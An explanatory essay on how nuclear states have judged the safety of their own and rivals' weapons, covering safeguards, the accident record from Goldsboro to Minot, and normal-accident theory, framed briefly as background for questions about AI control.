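# How nuclear states have judged their own arsenals and their rivals', and what that suggests about AI control

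## What makes a nuclear arsenal safe, and who judges it?

Nine states possess nuclear weapons. Each has to keep them ready for war and also make sure that nobody sets one off by accident or without orders. The people, procedures and equipment it uses to do this make up its command and control. Governments judge how well their own systems work and, usually from much thinner evidence, how well their rivals' systems work. Officials have often called their own weapons safe while doubting the other side's. The confidence gap is the difference between how safe a state believes its own arsenal to be and how safe it believes a rival's to be. Governments have begun to ask similar questions about artificial intelligence, namely whether they and their competitors can keep very capable systems under human control.

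### Four dangers

"Safe" can mean protection against any of four things, and a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

An accidental detonation is a nuclear explosion that nobody ordered, caused by a fire, an impact or a technical fault. In a typical weapon, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium, called the pit, and squeezes it until a chain reaction begins. If the shell goes off unevenly, there should be no nuclear explosion, but the blast can scatter plutonium. That happened near Palomares in Spain in January 1966, after an American B-52 bomber collided with its refuelling tanker, and the United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. In *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012), Raymond Wolfgang, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, none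 with a nuclear yield. Sandia is one of the three US weapons laboratories.

Unauthorized use is a launch or detonation by someone without the legal authority to order it. *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (Arceneaux, 2015) draws on the political scientist Peter Feaver to describe two ways it could happen. A person or group might subvert the chain of command for their own ends, or a field commander in a crisis might fire to avoid what looks like certain defeat. Such a commander is harder to screen out because he need not be mad or disloyal.

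A false warning occurs when an early-warning system signals an attack that is not happening. It matters most to a state that plans to launch on warning, meaning to fire before the incoming missiles land. Such a plan needs sensors that detect the attack early, a president who decides within minutes and commanders who launch at once. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for the Minuteman land-based missile, became the most persistent critic of the policy, according to the National Security Archive (2019). In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) called launch on warning "infeasible and unsafe" because he doubted that the sensors and the command system were reliable enough. A launch on a false warning would be fully authorized, since the president would give the order, the correct codes would go out and every lock would open as designed.

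Finally, theft can involve whole weapons or the material inside them, which is easier to lose. In 1992 a thief took 1.5 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium from the Luch Production Association in Russia. The *Annual Report to Congress* (2006), a yearly assessment of Russian nuclear security by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes this case among several others.

### Always and never

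American weapons officials speak of an "always/never rule": the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off otherwise. Feaver called this a dilemma because the two demands conflict. Arceneaux takes "always" to mean that enough weapons, and enough of the links to the leaders who command them, survive an enemy's first strike to hit back. If only the president can release the weapons, an enemy might disarm the country by killing the president. Leaders can guard against that by giving commanders permission in advance, as Eisenhower did in a memorandum. A chapter on pre-delegation in *Understanding Cyber Conflict* treats that memorandum as the model case of authorizing force without knowing when or how anyone will use it. But each officer with such permission is one more person who could fire wrongly. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and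 Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders fire early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely even when neither side has crossed the other's declared red line.

A coded lock makes a missile safer but less ready to launch. If a crew cannot launch until someone outside sends a code, a rogue crew cannot start a war, but a loyal crew whose communications the enemy has cut cannot retaliate. Even when communications work, the code takes time to arrive and enter. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, once argued against locks on nuclear weapons, saying that no single device could increase both safety and readiness.

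Accounts differ on how the Air Force then used the lock on Minuteman. Blair (2015) maintained that until 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeroes before they turned their launch keys, and that every crew knew the number. If so, the lock was in place but protected against nothing. When Congress asked, the military replied that no code of eight zeroes had ever enabled a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014). Blair did not withdraw the claim. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar quoted by the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), reviewed Blair's information and judged him right that the Air Force generally resisted safeguards that might make the weapons harder to use in an emergency. Lewis supported the claim about the code less firmly.

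*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, a post by the blogger Milan, reprints a passage by Scott Sagan, whose study of American nuclear accidents appeared in 1993. Sagan writes that political leaders wanted forces that could destroy a huge range of targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after absorbing a nuclear attack. They also wanted no serious accidents, accidental detonations or unauthorized use. Sagan concluded that they had asked the military "to do the impossible".

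### What each safeguard prevents

The simplest early protection against accidents was to keep the pit, the bomb's nuclear core, in a separate container until the aircrew inserted it during the flight. If no pit was on board, a crash could set off the explosive without spreading plutonium. But nobody could insert a pit into a missile warhead in flight, and loose pits were hard to track and exposed workers to radiation. In the late 1950s designers moved to sealed weapons, which contained their nuclear material from the day they were made. This improved readiness, but protection against accidents now had to come from the weapon's design.

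Carl Walske set numerical safety limits for nuclear weapons in a letter of March 1968, two months after a B-52 carrying four of them crashed and burned near Thule, Greenland. He chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission. His criteria still apply. In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. In a crash, fire or lightning strike, it must not exceed one in a million per accident. Both limits apply only until the weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they do not cover what happens after a person enters the right ones.

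One-point safety concerns the shell of conventional explosive. If the shell goes off at a single point, for example because a bullet or a fragment hits it, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must again not exceed one in a million. The shell can still explode and spread plutonium, as at Palomares. Insensitive high explosive reduces that danger, because it is so hard to set off by shock or heat that the US Department of Energy regards accidental initiation as a negligible risk. It is also heavier and bulkier than ordinary explosive, and designers have left it out of some weapons that could not otherwise meet their military requirements. In those warheads, the always/never dilemma is a trade-off between safety and the weapon's weight and size. Neither one-point safety nor insensitive explosive prevents a nuclear explosion if the weapon's own circuits fire the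 shell correctly.

Environmental sensing devices (the Pentagon's current term is "trajectory sensing subsystem") keep a weapon's arming circuit open until they detect the sequence of movements expected in a real delivery. An accelerometer, for example, can detect that a missile is in flight. These devices protect a weapon in a bunker or on a burning truck, but they give less protection when an accident resembles a delivery. In January 1961 a B-52 lost its right wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. The parachute on one opened, much as it would have over a target. The sensors also cannot distinguish an authorized launch from an unauthorized one, because the flight is the same.

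For stray electricity, modern American warheads rely on switches called stronglinks. Designers enclose the parts that fire the weapon behind a barrier, and current can get in only through two stronglinks, each of which opens to its own unique pattern of pulses. A human operator has to supply one pattern, and the flight of the weapon triggers the other. The arithmetic behind the one-in-a-million figure is simple: each switch has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of opening wrongly, and

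10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

Wolfgang says the requirement is split in this way because proving a one-in-a-million failure rate for a single part is impractical. Engineers would have to test tens or hundreds of thousands of copies, far more than the factories would ever make for the weapons themselves. They therefore calculate the official figure on the assumption that the two switches fail independently, but a fuel fire could ruin both at once. To cover that case, designers add a weaklink, a component that the weapon needs in order to fire and that fails at a much lower temperature than the stronglinks do. Wolfgang compares the pair to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The accuracy of the figure still depends on how well designers anticipate what can happen to a weapon. In December 1964 a B-58 bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and burned with five weapons on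 board, exposing them to extreme cold and then intense heat, a combination that their designers had not anticipated. Wolfgang presents the modern approach as a response to such surprises and acknowledges that no weapon is completely safe.

Other safeguards are meant to stop people. Under the two-person rule, nobody may have access to a nuclear weapon alone. At least two screened people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The rule stops a lone saboteur and catches many honest mistakes, but it does not stop two people who agree with each other. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed without the right code. It works well against a thief or a soldier acting alone, but it does not stop someone who has the code or protect the weapon from fire or impact. An article in War on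 the Rocks explains that PALs chiefly protect weapons in transit and storage, and that crews unlock them beforehand on silo-based and submarine-launched missiles. To launch those missiles, crews need a separate launch or authorization code from outside.

### Who does the judging

In the United States, the armed services have custody of the weapons for most of their lives and run most of the checks, from screening staff to staging mock attacks on their own sites. The officials who certify the weapons are thus also the ones who must be ready to use them. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, states that all American warheads meet the safety criteria and are "extremely safe". It also acknowledges that not every warhead has every available safety feature, because designers trade some of them against performance. Peter Hayes (2026) argues in *Analysis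 of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01 Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing* that the methods US Strategic Command uses to estimate its own reliability may give commanders false confidence that strikes will go as planned and that they will keep control of a nuclear war.

The weapons laboratories know the hardware better than anyone and answer to a different department from the armed services. In 1968 Jack Howard, a Sandia vice president, set up an Independent Safety Assessment Group. In the 1970s Sandia and the government's energy agency reviewed the entire stockpile and identified improvements, including refitting some weapons and retiring others. This was a real check on the services, though the laboratories were judging weapons they had helped design.

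Political leaders set the standards, as Walske's committee did, but they learn about the arsenal mostly from reports by the people who run it. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the eight zeroes, the Air Force prepared the document that answered it.

Foreign intelligence services have the least evidence to work with. In the 1970s the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon, produced a history of American command and control from 1945 to 1972 and a companion volume on the Soviet system. Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning* lists the American volume's sources as records of the Secretaries of Defense and the Joint Chiefs, and the services' official histories. The Soviet volume relied on so much secret intelligence, including intercepts and estimates, that the institute published it separately.

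The yearly US assessments of Russia show what a rival can and cannot learn about an arsenal. In 2006 and 2011, American intelligence judged an accidental or unauthorized launch of a Russian weapon "highly unlikely" as long as existing safeguards stayed in force, but warned that its concern would rise if central authority broke down. It was far less reassured about theft. The ODNI's *Annual Report to Congress* (2011) states that Russia had refused American staff access to sites that temporarily hold some warheads, and that nobody in Washington knew how much material had gone missing since the Soviet collapse. For much of the rest, the analysts had to rely on public statements by Russian officials, who contradicted one another. Igor Valynkin, who headed the directorate that guards the warheads, said that his forces had twice thwarted terrorists scouting storage sites. In December 2005 he declared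 that nobody had tried to enter the sites and that theft was "impossible". His successor announced in 2007 that the supposed terrorists had been people picking mushrooms.

Valynkin and the American analysts were judging the same arsenal, so their disagreement is not in itself a confidence gap. Washington's gap is the difference between its judgment of Russian weapons and its judgment of its own, and the size of that gap depends on the danger. Washington's view that accidental or unauthorized use of Russian weapons is "highly unlikely" is fairly close to what the Pentagon claims for American weapons, but its judgments of the risk of theft differ widely between the two arsenals.

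A government that trusts its rival's arsenal less than its own may be right, because arsenals do differ. The same American reports described hazing, suicides and accidental shootings among the troops who guard Russian nuclear sites, and the stolen uranium was real. Arceneaux found that India and Pakistan had built markedly different command systems, mainly because soldiers play different parts in each country's politics. Showing that a government distrusts its rival too much would require judging both sides by the same standard, but Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019), reporting on a workshop of fifty specialists at Stanford University, noted that no common standards exist for the performance of nuclear command systems. The main evidence is therefore each side's history of accidents, false alarms and thefts, much of which is secret. The American analysts complained that Russia typically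 does not reveal the results of its investigations into seized nuclear material.

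## What did American officials claim about their arsenal, and what did the record show?

Much of the American accident record is now public, largely because journalists and archivists kept requesting documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Eric Schlosser obtained several of the most important for *Command and Control*, his 2013 history of American nuclear weapons and their accidents. We can now compare what officials told the president, the allies and the public with what weapons engineers were writing at the time.

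### The assurances of 1958

In March 1958, as sealed weapons were entering the stockpile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that such a weapon could not detonate unless "four separate control mechanisms" operated, and that this and other controls made an accidental nuclear explosion a "negligible factor". In August an officer told Eisenhower that, with proper controls, the probability "approaches zero". Both documents appear in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), from the National Security Archive, a research centre at George Washington University that collects declassified records.

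Eisenhower and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs reassured Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, about weapons safety before either American knew that sealed weapons were coming. But Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that if the conventional explosive in one of these new weapons went off in a crash, it would scatter plutonium, and the authorities might have to evacuate people and clean up the land. On 11 March 1958 a B-47 bomber accidentally dropped an older type of bomb near Florence, South Carolina. Its explosive went off on impact, wrecking Walter Gregg's house and injuring him and five relatives. The aircraft carried no nuclear capsule, so the blast spread no plutonium.

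In February 1959 General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command and its nuclear bombers, called an accidental detonation "extremely remote". That month Sandia finished a study, apparently drafted by Carl Carlson, a young physicist. He also thought a detonation unlikely, and put the risk that a weapon would go off spontaneously at one in a hundred million. But that figure left out human error, and the armed services had been reluctant to give Carlson their accident data. He concluded that as long as the country wanted its weapons ready, safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". He also warned that others might mistake an accident for the first blow of a nuclear war.

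### Goldsboro, January 1961

Two years later, a crash tested the controls the Joint Chiefs had relied on. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two Mark 39 hydrogen bombs fell out, each with a yield of four megatons. The plane was on airborne alert, a programme in which the Strategic Air Command kept some bombers in the air with weapons on board. Five of the eight crew survived.

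Within weeks, Sandia's engineers had reconstructed what happened to each bomb. In a normal attack, releasing the bomb pulls out a set of safety pins. At Goldsboro, the aircraft pulled on the lanyards attached to those pins as it broke apart, much as a deliberate release would have. With the first bomb's pins out, its generator could supply it with electric power. Its parachute opened, which activated several more components, including a battery. The bomb then went through the normal sequence until it reached the arm/safe switch, which the crew had left on "safe". It landed almost intact.

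The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke apart when it hit the ground. The arm/safe switch had prevented the first bomb from exploding. In the second, the impact turned that switch to "armed" but also ruined its contacts.

Power had complained about the lanyards in 1959 because he thought a different arrangement would work better in operations. After the crash, Sandia's analysts asked the Air Force to speed up a modification, already under way, that would remove the lanyards. Unusually, the commander and the engineers both favored the change, but it came too late for this aircraft.

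Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, later said that the United States had escaped a nuclear explosion by "literally the failure of two wires to cross". Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the North Carolina accident in 1969. The radio station KVPR (2013) quoted his conclusion that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He also wrote that the Mark 39 lacked adequate safety for airborne alert, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a Cold War nuke almost exploded in North Carolina*.

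The accident can also be read as more reassuring, because nobody had armed the bomb and the switch kept it from exploding, as intended. But in *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser said that engineers later found other switches of the same type to be defective. The breakup alone had also carried one bomb past all but the last of its separate controls. The Pentagon told the public none of this. In its published account, it reported that one bomb "received little impact damage", that the other broke apart, and that there was no explosion and no hazard in the area.

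### Palomares, January 1966

Five years later the accident that Strauss had foreseen happened over Spain. On 17 January 1966 a B-52 on airborne alert was refuelling above the coast when it collided with its tanker. Seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft died. One of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs came down on land in fairly good condition. The conventional explosive in two others went off when they hit the ground, and the fourth fell into the sea. (The Archive's 2014 account has the explosive going off in three bombs, but the Pentagon counts two.)

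Neither blast set off a nuclear explosion, but both spread plutonium over the fields of Palomares. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), by the Center for Defense Information, a Washington group critical of the Pentagon, describes the search for the fourth bomb. The Navy sent 33 vessels and about 3,000 people. A small research submarine found the bomb about 2,500 feet down, and after several failed attempts the Navy raised it on 7 April, eighty days after the collision.

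While that search went on, American officials would neither confirm nor deny that a bomb was missing, both because this was standing policy for weapons abroad and because the Spanish government had asked them to avoid the nuclear aspect. Air Force press officers told reporters that "the thing that is not a bomb" had still not turned up. The officers knew exactly what they were looking for, so overconfidence seems the wrong word, but the same policy kept Spaniards and Americans from judging how safe the flights were. In 1985 the State Department commissioned a history of Palomares and of the 1968 crash at Thule to draw lessons from them. In the foreword, Colonel Michael Seaton wrote that the harm to national security from a future accident would depend largely on how well the governments managed the emergency.

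The airborne alert flights continued for two more years, until 1968. The introduction to the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons* gives three reasons for ending them: the accidents, particularly Palomares and Thule; the rising cost; and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack and respond quickly. Listing the accidents first suggests that they mattered, but by then the missiles had also made the bombers less necessary.

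### Damascus, September 1980

The Titan II, the largest American missile, burned liquid fuel and carried a nine-megaton warhead, the most powerful in the arsenal. The Air Force had planned to start replacing it in 1971 with the safer, solid-fuelled Minuteman. Instead, Henry Kissinger offered in arms control talks to give up the Titans if Moscow reduced its own largest missiles. The Soviets refused, and the Titans stayed in service.

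At about 6:30 p.m. on 18 September 1980, an airman doing maintenance in a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket. It fell some 70 feet, bounced and punched a hole in the missile's fuel tank, which began spraying fuel into the silo. By nine the Air Force had pulled its people out of the complex, and it then began evacuating the neighbours. The local commander wanted to open the silo door to let the vapour out. Scott Sagan recounts in *On the Brink*, his review of Schlosser's book in The American Scholar, that senior officers at Strategic Air Command headquarters overruled the commander. They feared that if the missile blew up with the door open, the warhead would fly out.

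Two airmen, Rex Hukle and Greg Devlin, broke into the complex with a crowbar and hand tools but could not open the inner blast doors. Two others, David Livingston and Jeff Kennedy, went in after them and got the maximum fuel-vapour readings. The missile exploded at about three in the morning, throwing the 740-ton door off the silo and the warhead some 200 yards, the outcome headquarters had kept the door shut to avoid.

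Accounts of the explosion differ. In Schlosser's version, as Sagan retells it, Livingston switched on a fan and a spark lit the vapour. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* puts the explosion a little later, when both men had returned to the surface to await instructions. Livingston died that day and 21 others were injured. The Air Force maintained that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but Kennedy strongly disputed this.

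The warhead's conventional explosive did not go off, and a recovery team found the warhead in one piece. The Pentagon reported no radioactive contamination. Schlosser found a record of alpha radiation directly on top of the weapon but nowhere else on the site.

Hans Mark, the secretary of the Air Force, defended both the warhead and the missile after the accident. He argued that only a carefully ordered series of events could set off the warhead, and that a worse fire would be more likely to interrupt the series than complete it (The Press, *N-warhead blown clear*, 1980). The warhead had just survived an explosion and a long flight, so the evidence supported him, at least for this accident. He also told reporters, "I believe that the Titan missile system is a perfectly safe system to operate," and added that "accidents happen".

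The Air Force's own figures contradicted that second claim. It had counted 125 leaks at Titan sites between 1975 and 1979, as The Christian Science Monitor reported within days of the explosion in *No danger from Titan warhead seen by US Defense Department*. In January 1978 a leak at the same Damascus complex had sent a toxic cloud 3,000 feet long across a highway. Another leak that year killed two airmen in Kansas. In 1965 a fire in a Titan silo in Arkansas had killed 53 workers. Including Livingston, these accidents had killed 56 people. A congressional inquiry nevertheless found the Titan II programme essentially reliable, though it recommended better communication with local officials and a change to the neither-confirm-nor-deny policy, under which the Strategic Air Command had refused to admit that the missile carried a warhead.

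### The official count of 32

The Pentagon compiled its best-known list of nuclear accidents because of the Damascus accident, according to *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013), a post on the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. Over the winter of 1980–81, researchers from the Defense and Energy departments searched the services' records and settled on 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. The total had been 17 in the first public list of 1968 and 27 by 1977, according to Maggelet and Oskins's *How Many Broken Arrows?* (2014). ("Broken Arrow" is the military's code name for a serious nuclear weapons accident.) The Pentagon said that to the best of its knowledge the list was complete, and that an unreported early accident was "possible but not likely".

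To make the list, an event had to involve a nuclear weapon or one of its components and cause at least one of six results: an unauthorized launch or use that might start a war, a nuclear detonation, a conventional explosion or fire in the weapon, radioactive contamination, theft or loss, or a public hazard, "actual or implied". The services put lesser events in other categories. In 1968 the Pentagon had included a Navy warhead that was dented in an eight-foot fall, but the event later came off the list because it counted as a "significant incident". False warnings of attack, such as those that American computers produced in 1979 and 1980, did not count because they involved no weapon.

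A strict reading of the definition includes some events that posed no danger of a nuclear explosion. Schlosser counts 16 of the 32 as such events, because the bomb was not fully assembled or had no nuclear material in it. He also found at least one unlisted accident that looks much more serious. In January 1961, days before the Goldsboro crash, a pilot at Lakenheath in England started the engines of an F-100 fighter on alert, and its fuel tanks dropped onto the runway and caught fire. Flames engulfed the hydrogen bomb under the aircraft before firefighters put them out. The American and British governments denied that it had happened. An almost identical accident had happened at a Pacific base in January 1959, and the Pentagon did list it, although the bomb's nuclear capsule was nowhere near the aircraft. Under the definition, the Lakenheath fire ought to count as at least an implied public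 hazard.

Maggelet and Oskins note that the list also omits four accidents during launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in the Pacific in 1962, although the Pentagon had announced at least two of them to the press at the time. They do not know why the Pentagon left them out. One possible explanation is that the list covers only "operational weapons", which may exclude missiles launched for tests.

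The count of lesser incidents depends on whose records are used. Schlosser obtained *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons*, a secret letter that the Defense Atomic Support Agency wrote in October 1967 for commanders and others responsible for the weapons. It covers about 1,000 events between July 1957 and March 1967. Many were trivial, and the total is not comparable to the Pentagon's count of 32 accidents. But two of Sandia's leading safety engineers first saw the letter when Schlosser showed it to them, and they hadn't known about many of the events.

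Other estimates count different things. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* mentions a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Newsweek reported that Kennedy, on becoming president, heard of more than 60 nuclear accidents since the Second World War, while the Pentagon's list has 21 up to and including Goldsboro.

Some mishaps probably left no record, so Schlosser refuses to give a true total of mishaps. Harold Agnew, a physicist who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, told him about a visit to a NATO base in 1960. Agnew watched a crew pull out an atomic bomb's arming wires while unloading it from an aircraft, which started the arming sequence.

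The wording of the entries matters as well as their number. In December 1964 a small rocket fired by accident in a Minuteman silo in South Dakota and knocked the warhead 75 feet to the floor. The Pentagon states in its summary that all safety devices operated properly. Sandia's engineers agreed that nothing suggested the warhead's electrical parts had operated, but they worried about the recovery. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which published their report, the Air Force was ready to move the warhead without outside advice. A weapons laboratory official persuaded it to wait, because rocket engineers feared that static electricity could trigger a detonation. Sandia's engineers wrote that a careless recovery could have left the weapon in a more dangerous state, and they asked for laboratory staff to go to future accidents "whether requested or not".

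The Pentagon opened its list by noting that there had never been even a partial accidental nuclear detonation, and Schlosser agrees. He credits the weapons designers, military discipline and a good deal of luck. How much does that clean record say about the odds? Suppose, as a simplification, that every accident had the same independent chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion. The chance of getting through *n* accidents without one is then

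(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each of the 32 accidents had about a 9 percent chance of causing a nuclear detonation, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. If only Schlosser's 16 relevant accidents count, the same is true at about 17 percent each. Even if all 1,000 events in the 1967 letter had been real tests of the weapons, which they were not, a 0.3 percent chance of detonation per event would still fit the record. That is about 3,000 times the one-in-a-million limit that Walske set in 1968.

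These are upper limits, and the true chance may have been far lower. Newer weapons also have better protection than most of those on the list, and Schlosser thinks today's weapons are far safer than any before them. But a history without a nuclear explosion is too short to establish that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million standard. Officials have to rely on engineering analysis for that, and Sandia's own safety supervisor judged the Mark 39's protection inadequate.

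### Weapons in the wrong place

The Pentagon lists no Broken Arrow after 1980, but disputes and failures continued. In the 1980s, safety specialists questioned the safety of a nuclear missile that B-52s carried on alert, and senior Pentagon and Energy Department officials responded with what the National Security Archive calls "evasive actions". After a senator took an interest and the Washington Post reported the problem, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime at the end of 1990.

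In August 2007 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads to a B-52. Nobody checked the type of warhead because, according to Sagan, everyone assumed that someone else would. The pilots flew the missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana, believing the warheads were conventional. The plane sat at the two bases for a total of more than 24 hours without the armed guards that nuclear weapons require.

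The danger was that the people responsible did not know the missiles carried nuclear warheads, although no warhead was close to exploding and the missiles never left Air Force hands. Sagan points out that if the bomber had run into trouble, its crew would not have followed the emergency procedures for nuclear weapons, such as jettisoning the missiles if necessary. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) mentions the Minot flight alongside an error from a year earlier, when the military mistakenly sent nose-cone assemblies for Minuteman missiles to Taiwan.

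The Minot incident eventually led to a shake-up of the Air Force's leadership, but it would not count as an accident under the 1981 definition because nothing burned, exploded, leaked or went missing for good. Russia's lapses, which American intelligence was criticising in the same years, were worse, but American officials could not claim that they always knew where their own warheads and missile parts were.

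## Why did the organisations that ran the weapons learn so little from accidents?

The Air Force had some sixty years of accidents to learn from by August 2007, when a crew at Minot loaded the wrong missiles. Sagan had already tried to explain why the Air Force learned so little in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He searched formerly secret archives for close calls unknown to outsiders, and used them to test two theories of how organisations handle dangerous technology. High reliability theorists think a good organisation can make such technology very safe, while normal accident theorists think no organisation can do this for some technologies.

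### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He thought two features, interactive complexity and tight coupling, decide how prone a system is to disaster. A system has high interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. It is tightly coupled when each step follows the last quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack, so trouble in one part reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both features will eventually have serious accidents, however careful its staff, and that nobody should build it if those accidents would be catastrophic.

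On this view, more safeguards may not help. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* that extra warnings and backups make a system more complex and so may cause new kinds of accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites a near meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium installed only for extra safety broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

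Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues instead studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grid management, where people do dangerous work year after year with few disasters. They attributed this record to leaders who rank safety alongside performance and get everyone to agree on that, backup staff and equipment, training that builds a culture of reliability, and close study of accidents and near misses. On the carriers they also noticed informal networks among the crew that became active only when something unexpected happened fast. *Learning Processes for crisis management* records that La Porte and Perrow were debating the two views in print by 1994.

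The two camps disagree about redundancy and discipline. High reliability theorists expect a second safeguard to catch what the first misses. Perrow thought the second might fail along with the first, and that people who feel protected take more risks. High reliability theorists also value strong discipline because they expect a well-trained crew to do the right thing without waiting for orders. In his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, Sagan replies that a close-knit unit may care too much about its reputation, look down on outsiders and dissenters, and cover up its mistakes.

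High reliability theorists also expect organisations to learn by trial and error. Sagan doubts this because senior people have good reason to blame the operator after an accident. Doing so clears them, and firing one person usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this and report as little as they can. Sagan added these conflicts of interest to Perrow's theory, which had concentrated on the structure of the technology.

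In *Limits of safety* (1995), a summary for a scientific meeting, Sagan named three things that limit how safe nuclear organisations can be. The organisations are highly complex, so redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. They are tightly coupled, so when one system fails, others soon fail too. Their members also have parochial interests, in their own unit or career, that limit what the organisation learns.

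He regarded the United States as a tough test of these claims. Its armed forces were highly professional and civilians firmly controlled them, so any problems he found there would probably be worse in other countries.

### The bomber over Thule

In the late 1950s, in response to the Soviet long-range missile programme, the United States began building a chain of early-warning radars, including one at Thule in Greenland. The Strategic Air Command planned to launch its vulnerable bombers when the radars detected an attack. But if the link to Thule went dead, nobody could tell whether communications had failed or a Soviet warhead had destroyed the base. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which was responsible for warning, therefore equipped the base with "bomb alarms", sensors that would report a nuclear explosion by radio.

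The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 circling over Thule so that the crew could see whether the base was still there. It wanted to be absolutely sure, and Sagan adds that it also wanted the means of warning under its own control.

The commanders now had three separate sources of information, but the bombers on this mission belonged to the airborne alert force and carried hydrogen bombs. If one had crashed on the base and a bomb had gone off, the radar link would have gone dead, the bomb alarm would have correctly reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would have stopped answering the radio. Officers in the United States would have had three signs of a Soviet attack, all caused by one American accident. According to Sagan, nobody in the Pentagon or at the Strategic Air Command's headquarters had imagined this.

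A little arithmetic, with invented numbers, explains why such an oversight matters so much. Let *a* be the yearly chance that the radar link goes dead for an innocent reason, and let *b* be the chance that the second source then wrongly confirms an attack. If the two are independent, the chance of a confirmed false warning is *ab*. With both at one in a hundred, that is one in ten thousand. Now add a chance *c* of a single accident that produces both signs together. The total is roughly

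*ab* + *c*.

If *c* is one in a thousand, the true risk is eleven times what the planners calculated. A third independent source would shrink the first term but not *c*. If that source is an aircraft carrying hydrogen bombs, it increases *c*.

The B-52 that crashed near Thule in January 1968 was on this mission, and it came down on the sea ice a few miles from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, so the chain of events that worried Sagan went no further than the crash. The later steps were always unlikely, because the bombs' designers had worked to prevent a nuclear yield in a crash, and even after a nuclear explosion at Thule, commanders might have noticed that no other target had been hit. Still, the planners had overlooked the risk rather than judged it to be small.

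Even after the airborne alert ended that year, the Strategic Air Command still planned to fly armed B-52s above Thule in future crises, when officers would have been most likely to take an explosion there as the start of a war.

### October 1962

Several of Sagan's other cases come from the Cuban missile crisis, the two-week confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba. At the start of the crisis, the Strategic Air Command secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. It then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a scheduled test. If Soviet intelligence had learned of the nine warheads, a launch from the same base could have looked like the start of a war. Sagan found that nobody responsible had thought this through. Arming and testing missiles were both familiar jobs, and the danger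 came from doing them side by side during a crisis.

On 28 October NORAD received a report that a nuclear-armed missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. Officers discovered the mistake only when no explosion came. A radar operator had inserted a test tape simulating an attack from Cuba, and control room staff took it for a real one. Craig adds in *Testing Organisation Man*, an article on Sagan's book, that a satellite came into the radar's view near Cuba just as the tape began to run, so the simulation seemed to confirm a real sighting. Both of Perrow's features are present. Nobody had planned for a test tape and a satellite to coincide, and a missile from Cuba would have left only minutes to work out what had happened.

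Craig also retells an episode from three days earlier. Officials had warned of Soviet saboteurs, and a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder. This set off the wrong alarm at an air base in neighbouring Wisconsin, one that meant war might have begun. The pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. The mistake had spread from one state to another before anyone checked it, though there was still just enough time to intervene.

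At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, by contrast, officers knowingly and seriously violated the Minuteman missile's safety rules. At the height of the crisis, they rigged their missiles so that they could launch them immediately and on their own. When investigators looked into it after the crisis, someone altered the evidence so that higher authorities would not learn that officers had given themselves the means to launch an unauthorized attack.

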